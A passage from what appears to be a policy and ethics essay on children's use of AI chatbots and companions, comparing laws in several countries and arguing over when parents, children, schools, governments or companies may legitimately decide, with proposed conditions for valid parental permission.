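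OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then turn off memory or set hours when the chatbot is unavailable. The parent can't read the conversations but may get an alert if the teenager seems to be in serious distress. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent finds out. Because the teenager can refuse, this arrangement is closer to assent than anything in the CHATBOT Act. In California, however, the protective settings will stay fixed from July 2027 even if the teenager unlinks the accounts.

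Companies can also withdraw features at short notice. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it worked on parental controls. Prosecutors can also use older laws to put pressure on companies. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection law, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

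### Outside the United States

Australia has gone furthest in overriding parents, but on social media rather than chatbots. Since December 2025, the largest platforms have had to keep out children under 16, even if a parent consents. For AI companions, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 instead require services to check users' ages before exposing them to sexual content or material that encourages self-harm.

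In the European Union, an online service that relies on consent to process a child's data must get that consent from a parent if the child is below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. A law Italy passed in September 2025 requires a parent's permission before a child under 14 uses AI at all. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bars schools from using AI to infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A parent can't waive either prohibition. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with parents able to permit use from 13.

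Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they create. An app where a child talks privately to a single companion may fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would close that gap.

China combines parental permission with close state control over design. Draft rules that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would require a guardian's explicit permission before a minor uses AI for emotional companionship. Companies would have to identify likely minors even when users hadn't given their age, and let guardians block particular characters and see summaries of use. In schools, education ministry guidelines from May 2025 bar primary pupils from using open-ended chatbots on their own. The county that Strömberg and colleagues studied illustrates how hard such guidance is to enforce at home.

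### Objections from both sides

Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the parental controls themselves. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026), he calls the bill a one-size-fits-all mandate for teenagers' access to AI. Parents who trust their 16-year-old to use a chatbot unsupervised could still allow it, but only after completing a procedure that Congress designed. Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* adds that the bill would fix one product design for every chatbot. It also warns that adults would have to prove their age. The bill doesn't require this, but a company worried about liability might well check everyone.

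The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose donors include technology companies, defends parental control. Ambrose (2026), writing for it in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age checks for all users, legal time limits and bans on chatbots for all minors. She argues that bans cut children off from useful tools without addressing the actual risks. She would rather have parents mark a device once as a child's, and the device would then signal this to every app on it. California's age signal already works somewhat like this, although it is compulsory. Ambrose considers the CHATBOT Act flawed but praises its emphasis on parents, which Mullin attacks.

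A more specific complaint about New York's law is that it will take away useful tutors. The state's main business lobby opposed an earlier draft, arguing that it would cover educational and research tools (The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*), and an industry group repeated the warning about tutoring after the signing (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). The final law exempts chatbots that provide research and technical assistance, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A general chatbot remains legal for homework if the company removes the 12 features, but that may be hard. A chatbot that told a pupil "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might be giving a personal opinion, and one that called itself her maths tutor might be claiming a professional relationship. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy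 Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined. Until the attorney general clarifies them, cautious companies may exclude minors.

Others think the rules are too weak. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that some groups wanted amendments to strengthen Adam's Law while it was still a bill, and that a coalition of trade associations called it overly prescriptive. The groups that wanted a stronger law have some reason to be disappointed with the final text. It keeps auditors' full reports confidential and gives the public only a summary. A child who sues over emotional harm must show serious distress. The law also counts psychological harm only if it is severe, which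 is close to the harm threshold courts apply to parents.

### Development over years

None of the American texts would require a company to study how children fare after years of using its product. COPPA covers data, and New York's law covers what a chatbot may do in a conversation. Adam's Law requires an assessment of four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. A chatbot that wrote a pupil's essays from age 11 to 14 could pass, because a child who never learns to organise an argument hasn't clearly suffered any of the four.

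The CHATBOT Act would commission government research on how chatbots affect children's relationships and mental health, and on the effects of flattery. It doesn't mention learning. As introduced, it allows two years for the study but only one year for the report of its findings, presumably by mistake.

England comes closest to addressing the question. In January 2026, its Department for Education updated its safety standards for AI products in schools to cover pupils' cognitive, emotional and social development. The standards also expect products to avoid simply giving pupils the answers. But they are guidance, and they don't cover general chatbots that pupils use at home. The EU's new toy safety regulation will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health from connected toys, but not until August 2030.

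## Who may legitimately decide, and on what conditions?

From July 2027, a mother in California will be able to let a chatbot remember what her ten-year-old son tells it about himself, but a mother in New York won't, even if she thinks it best for her child. Each law assigns the decision to someone, possibly the wrong person. Parents, children, schools, governments and companies all have some claim to decide how a child uses AI, and their claims conflict.

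### What gives parents a claim

The everyday argument for letting parents decide is that they know the child. A mother can often tell whether her son is lonely or simply likes being alone, and a regulator can't. The philosophers Brighouse and Swift make a deeper argument in *Family Values*. They think children need a close relationship with particular adults who have authority over them, and that this need is what justifies parents' rights.

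Swift argues in *Parents’ Rights, Children’s Religion* that children learn self-control and empathy from adults they love and want to resemble. Those adults have to act spontaneously, since a parent who chose every bedtime story from an official manual would be harder to love. Parents therefore need some discretion that nobody monitors. Swift also imagines robots that raise children slightly better than parents do, and thinks people could still reasonably refuse to hand their children over, because raising a child matters so much to many adults. But this interest explains only why adults may become parents, and the child's needs determine what they may do to the child.

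This account protects some choices about AI better than others. A father who uses ideas from an AI to play pirates with his daughter is doing what parental discretion is for. If he gives her an AI companion that she confides in instead of him, he is using his authority to weaken the relationship that justifies it. Brighouse and Swift (2017), in *Family Values Reconsidered*, also deny that parents have a right to give their children an advantage over others. Bedtime stories deserve protection because they are part of family life, even if they give a child an advantage. An expensive AI tutor isn't part of family life in that sense, so a government could presumably limit such tutors for fairness.

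Swift accepts that some parents will reject this view because they care more about a child following the right path than about the child learning to choose one. The account also has a practical gap when applied to AI, because a parent can know a child well without knowing how a product will affect her.

### The child's refusal and the child's privacy

A child's claim to decide grows with age, and for AI, a child's refusal deserves more weight than their agreement. In medicine, judges give more weight to agreement, because refusing treatment can be fatal. A girl who refuses an AI companion loses little, while her agreement is weak evidence because the companion is likely to be very good at pleasing her. Pupils can't usually refuse maths at school, but an eleven-year-old who doesn't want to tell a maths program how he is feeling has a good reason, and nobody needs to overrule him.

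How much privacy children should have from their parents is a harder question. Yu and colleagues showed parents and developmental psychology experts real conversations between young people and Character.ai characters. Parents tended to treat one mention of suicide or one flirtation as high risk, while experts looked for repetition over time. The parents wanted notifications about topics such as sex, drugs and bullying, but the experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis. The main study included eight parents and 13 experts, so the difference is only suggestive. Still, the experts' advice seems better for older teenagers, who may stop confiding in anything a parent reads, while the parents' approach makes more sense for a ten-year-old.

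Some children need privacy from their parents. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), a research review board can waive parental permission when asking for it would not protect the child, as with neglected or abused children, provided the board puts another safeguard in place. The CHATBOT Act's family accounts would let a father read his son's conversations with a chatbot, so a boy whose father hits him could not safely ask it what to do.

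### Schools and governments

Unlike most parents, schools can compare many pupils and test them without the AI. They can also help children whose parents have no time to consider these questions. Their weakness is that they need the help themselves. Lee (2026), in *Beta Testing Childhood*, cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of American public school teachers reported frequent job-related stress, and argues that schools are adopting AI ahead of the evidence because teachers are desperate for relief. A tool that saves a teacher five hours a week may be worth having, but the time saved doesn't show whether pupils learn more.

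The case for letting governments decide begins with the fact that children don't choose their parents. *Political Parenthood* (Strauss, 2025) sees parenthood as a political office that the law creates to give every child an adult with a duty of care, and that the law must therefore limit. Governments can also demand evidence from companies, which a single family cannot do. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) compares companions with medical devices, which need rigorous testing before sale, and argues that treating companions as a health matter would justify measures such as banning minors' access.

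Brighouse and Swift take seriously the objection that a liberal state shouldn't tell families what a good life is, but they point out that even people who want a neutral state accept that it may help children develop physically, cognitively and morally. They think emotional development is a little more controversial. On that reasoning, a rule that AI tutors must not weaken pupils' maths is easy to justify, but a ban on under-18s befriending machines needs a stronger argument, such as evidence of harm.

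Governments have not used their advantage well. Lee writes that a White House order of April 2025 promoted AI in classrooms from the earliest stages of education, and that Britain was paying for a classroom rollout while conceding that the evidence was limited. He adds that neither government had commissioned an assessment of the effects on children's brains. Lee runs a consultancy that advises schools on AI, so he has a stake in the subject, and he gives England too little credit for the standards it published in January. Still, a government that promotes a technology without asking for evidence has a weak case for overriding parents who are wary of it.

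### Companies and their defaults

The company that makes a chatbot decides first whether it remembers a child, sends the first message or claims to have feelings, and a parent who never opens the settings has accepted all of these choices. Companies have some advantages as decision-makers because they know the product best, they can correct a fault for millions of children in one day, and their systems can detect a suicidal message while the parents are asleep.

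But a company's income may depend on how much a child uses the product. *AI chatbots and companions*, from the Canadian children's hospital SickKids, describes memory, emotional affirmation and conversational intimacy as deliberate design choices to encourage repeated use and emotional disclosure. None of the 11 companion apps that Firmino and Vosloo discuss in depth had disclosed an assessment of its effects on children's rights, and some claimed that sharing sensitive data implied automatic consent. The incentive to encourage use is weaker for a firm that sells a maths tutor to a school at a fixed price per pupil, though the school may not renew if pupils don't use it. These conflicts are a good reason to hold companies responsible for safe defaults without relying on their judgment about what is good for a child.

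### Why a parent's permission may not be enough

Most current rules rely on parents, but parents see only part of what goes on. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,489 Reddit posts about AI companions from communities for teenagers with 139 from communities for parents.

| Share of posts that mention | Teenagers | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
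| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what an outsider can notice. A parent can see the light under the door at 1 a.m., and anyone who reads the log will notice a sexual message, but a daughter venting about a friend looks like any other conversation. Parents' responses followed the same logic. In their posts, 39% restricted access and 37% monitored use, but only 3% described using the system with the child.

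The two groups came from different families, and parents are probably more likely to post after an alarming discovery. An AI also sorted most of the posts, though it agreed fairly well with human coders. Even so, many parents who permit or forbid a companion probably judge it mainly by its sexual content, without knowing how much their child relies on it for comfort.

Products also change after a parent has agreed. Suppose a couple buy their son a plush toy because it tells stories. Three months later the company updates the software, and the toy begins to store what he says and ask him about it the next day, which his parents never agreed to.

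Even a parent who sees everything can't learn the long-term effects, because nobody knows them. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy documents and reports on children and AI published between 2020 and 2025, and only about 5% of this material explored how AI affects children's relationships and attachments (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026, *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*).

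Refusing also becomes harder as other families agree. If one boy in a class of 30 uses a chatbot for homework, the others lose almost nothing by going without. Once 25 use it, the teacher may set longer assignments, and the five who work unaided get lower homework marks even though they learn more. In the Chinese county, non-users did no worse in exams when many classmates used AI, so their learning did not suffer. But a 12-year-old cares about homework marks and what friends are doing, and a parent who refuses has to keep arguing against both.

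### Books, television and school

Parents' permission for AI can plausibly be valid before scientists have followed children for 20 years. If not knowing the long-term effects made permission invalid, parents could hardly choose anything for their children. Nobody ran a trial before parents let children watch television, and no parent can say how a particular school will shape a child by the age of 30.

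The comparison works less well against the other problems. A father can read a picture book before he hands it over, and it will have the same words next year. Television changes all the time, but critics and other parents see the same programmes and can complain about them. A companion's conversation is with one child only. Schools also respond to each child privately, but parents accept that because teachers are trained and answer to other adults. Video games and social media share several of these problems, so they are not unique to AI. The comparison suggests that permission can be valid without knowledge of the distant future, as long as somebody can see what is happening now and the product stays roughly as it was when the parent agreed.

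### Is this an experiment on children?

Some critics think the arrangement is illegitimate, whoever gives permission. After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions* calls chatbots and companions the next "uncontrolled mass experiment" on the world's children. Grindal (2026), in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, calls the spread of AI among children a generational experiment and thinks younger children face greater risk. If they are right, companies have skipped all the protections that children in research receive.

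Selling a product isn't research in the legal sense. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Selling a product isn't an experiment in the scientific sense either. The *Editors' Overview* of a set of papers on new technologies as experiments reports two objections. Hansson wants to keep experiments separate from observations of things that happen anyway. Kroes argues that control loses its usual meaning when applied to a technology in use across society.

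The critics can answer that this makes matters worse, because an experiment would at least produce knowledge. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* argues that anyone who treats a new technology as an experiment has to monitor its effects closely and be able to stop it. Companies release companions without committing to either.

van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, develops this idea into a set of rules. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of it to judge its risks and benefits, and he describes its release as a social experiment in fact, whatever its makers intend. Waiting for better knowledge has a cost here as well. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know what it does, and by the time they know, it may be too widespread to change.

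Van de Poel doesn't think individual consent can solve the problem. The information a sensible person would want before consenting may not exist, and where a risk falls on everyone, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. The veto problem is smaller for a companion than for a power station, since most of the risk falls on the child who uses it, but the lack of information applies fully. He replaces individual consent with 16 conditions, including monitoring, gradual release, approval by a democratically legitimate body, extra protection for vulnerable people, and the ability of those affected to influence the experiment and to leave it.

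Calling something an experiment can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, argues that people object to comparing two policies but not to a leader imposing one of them, untested, on everyone. In a study that Nautilus describes, many participants who read about such comparisons complained that nobody had asked for consent, but fewer than 1% raised consent when they read about a leader imposing an untested policy on everyone. A school district that gives an AI tutor to half its classes by lottery will probably get more complaints than one that gives it to all of them, although only the first district will find out whether the tutor works.

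Meyer limits the argument to low-risk comparisons that aim to help the people taking part, and also favours outside review. The argument also assumes that it would be acceptable to give everyone either option. That is plausible for two maths programs, but the dispute here is whether it is acceptable to give companions to lonely 12-year-olds.

After Babel would treat technologies that radically alter childhood as harmful until someone shows they are safe. This is reasonable for a toddler's companion, which offers little that a parent can't. But applying the rule to every system would have kept reading help from a 13-year-old who was about to drop out of school. After Babel confidently predicts that companions will replace children's relationships rather than add to them, but it also calls the research very sparse. Most young companion users in the Gallup survey had a strong in-person friendship.

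### Three children

The table shows the likely results of applying the harm threshold, the research categories and respect for the child's own say to the same three choices. The middle row assumes that a researcher, rather than a parent or school, wants to supply the system for a year.

| | Talking toy, age 3 | School maths tutor, age 11 | Companion, age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Parents may allow it | Parents and school may allow it | Parents may allow it unless the harm is serious |
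| Research categories | Hard to approve | Probably exempt if it only gives hints | Hard to approve for a lonely teenager |
| Child's own say | Too young to assent, but a refusal should count | The school should ask, but may overrule | Should carry most of the weight |

No court would stop parents from buying an AI toy for their three-year-old, and none should, because any harm is uncertain and gradual. A review board would be much more cautious about a study of the same toy. If it judged that a year with the toy carried more than minimal risk, it would look for a likely benefit to the child, and there is very little evidence that three-year-olds benefit. The category for research without direct benefit wouldn't help, since it covers studies of a disorder or condition, and being three years old doesn't count as either.

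The board may become more permissive for a bad reason. Minimal risk is judged against ordinary daily life, so once most three-year-olds own a talking toy, a board that reads the definition literally could find that these toys add no risk, even without any new evidence.

The child can't weigh any of this. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe a five-year-old whose AI toy ran out of battery and told him to find a charger, without prompting him to ask an adult. He began searching the house for one. A three-year-old would be at least as likely to comply. The parents may legitimately say yes, but the better decision is to wait or to keep the toy for games they join in.

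The standards come closest to agreement on the maths tutor. A tutor that gives hints is far below the harm threshold, and the exemption for ordinary classroom studies would probably cover a trial of it. An open chatbot that supplies answers would be harder to fit into that exemption now that the Turkish trial has found a loss. A school could therefore hand one out more easily than a researcher could study its effects. The school has a strong claim to decide on a maths tutor if it runs the tests, shows parents the results and has worksheets for children who do badly. Pupils' opinions are also useful evidence, although 11-year-olds may prefer whichever version is less work.

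The standards differ most for companions. If a 15-year-old girl talks to one for half an hour most evenings, sleeps well and sees her friends, nobody outside the family has grounds to intervene. If the companion encouraged her to hurt herself, or she gave up food and sleep for it, the case would be close to the threshold for intervention. A researcher who wanted to give companions to lonely teenagers, however, would struggle to show that they do at least as well as the alternatives, since texting another person relieved adults' loneliness more.

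Respect for the girl's own judgment, by contrast, favors letting her decide. At 15 she probably reasons about as well as an adult when she is calm, and English law might let her obtain contraception without her parents' consent. Her inability to fully understand a companion's long-term effects is a weak reason to stop her, since adults can't fully understand them either and are free to use one. A stronger objection is that her sense of what a friend is may still be forming, but that supports limits on how the companion may behave, such as a ban on acting hurt when she leaves, more than a veto for her mother. New York's law goes further and removes many of the features that would make it a companion. That seems too strict for a girl who is doing well, but it may be about right for one who is already isolated.

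### What would make permission valid?

Permission could still be a good basis for children's AI use if it came with conditions. Five seem worth proposing, most of them adapted from researchers' existing duties to volunteers or from van de Poel's requirements for new technologies.

**Evidence for the child's age group.** Companies would state what they had tested for each age band, on how many children and for how long. Research consent forms must, where appropriate, warn of unforeseeable risks, and a toy's box could likewise say that no one has studied the toy for longer than an afternoon. Lee instead proposes fixed tiers, with no unguarded generative AI from ages three to six, none at all from seven to nine, supervised use from 10 to 12, and supervised independence from 13. He argues that skills such as self-control and working memory develop within windows that never fully reopen. His closest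 evidence is a study of 667 primary-age children in which pandemic school closures set back growth in these skills by 11 to 12 months. But closures also took away teachers, friends and routine, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of half an hour with a tutor. Tiers are easy for parents to follow, but companies and governments should revise them as results come in.

**One condition could be a trial period that ends with a check without the AI.** Before a child starts with a tutor, a parent or teacher would have her do ten problems unaided, then ten similar ones, also unaided, after a month. Because the losses in China built up over half a year, the check needs to be repeated each term. Companions are harder to check. A family could try a week without one and watch the child's sleep, mood and time with friends, but a miserable week might mean that she depends on the companion or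 only that she misses something fun.

Consent to an AI tutor or companion should come with a workable way to leave. Research volunteers can leave at any time without losing benefits they are otherwise entitled to, and when appropriate, researchers must explain how an orderly end will work. A school that uses an AI tutor should keep a way to do the same lesson without AI. A company that offers a companion should wind it down over weeks and provide a copy of the conversations, even if the company is closing. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to give up their legal rights in a consent form, and a toy company shouldn't do so in its terms of use.

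A major change would require the parent's permission again, and a new feature would stay off until the parent agreed to it. The list of major changes has to be short, because parents who get a notice every fortnight will agree to them all without reading. It need only include new memory, a new ability to contact the child first, a switch to a very different model and a new owner. Parents would also be told about significant new findings, as research volunteers sometimes must be.

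Van de Poel wants the people affected by a new technology to influence how others run, adapt and stop it. For AI, that could mean seats for young adults who grew up with it on the bodies that set school policy and review companions. These young adults would include people who used a companion heavily and gave it up, as well as people who are glad they had one. A single seat would achieve little. Meyer notes that American review boards often have just one member from outside the institution, and that some research suggests these members are unsure of their role.

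Firms would bear most of the cost, which could favour the largest of them. A small charity that offers a free maths tutor over WhatsApp can't pay for trials in four age groups. The conditions should therefore be lighter where the risk is lower and mistakes are easier to fix. A tutor that gives hints would need little more than the termly check, while a companion for young children would need to meet all five conditions.

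Parents also can't enforce most of these conditions. A mother can test her daughter on fractions, but only a government can make a company publish its evidence or keep a companion running for a few more weeks.
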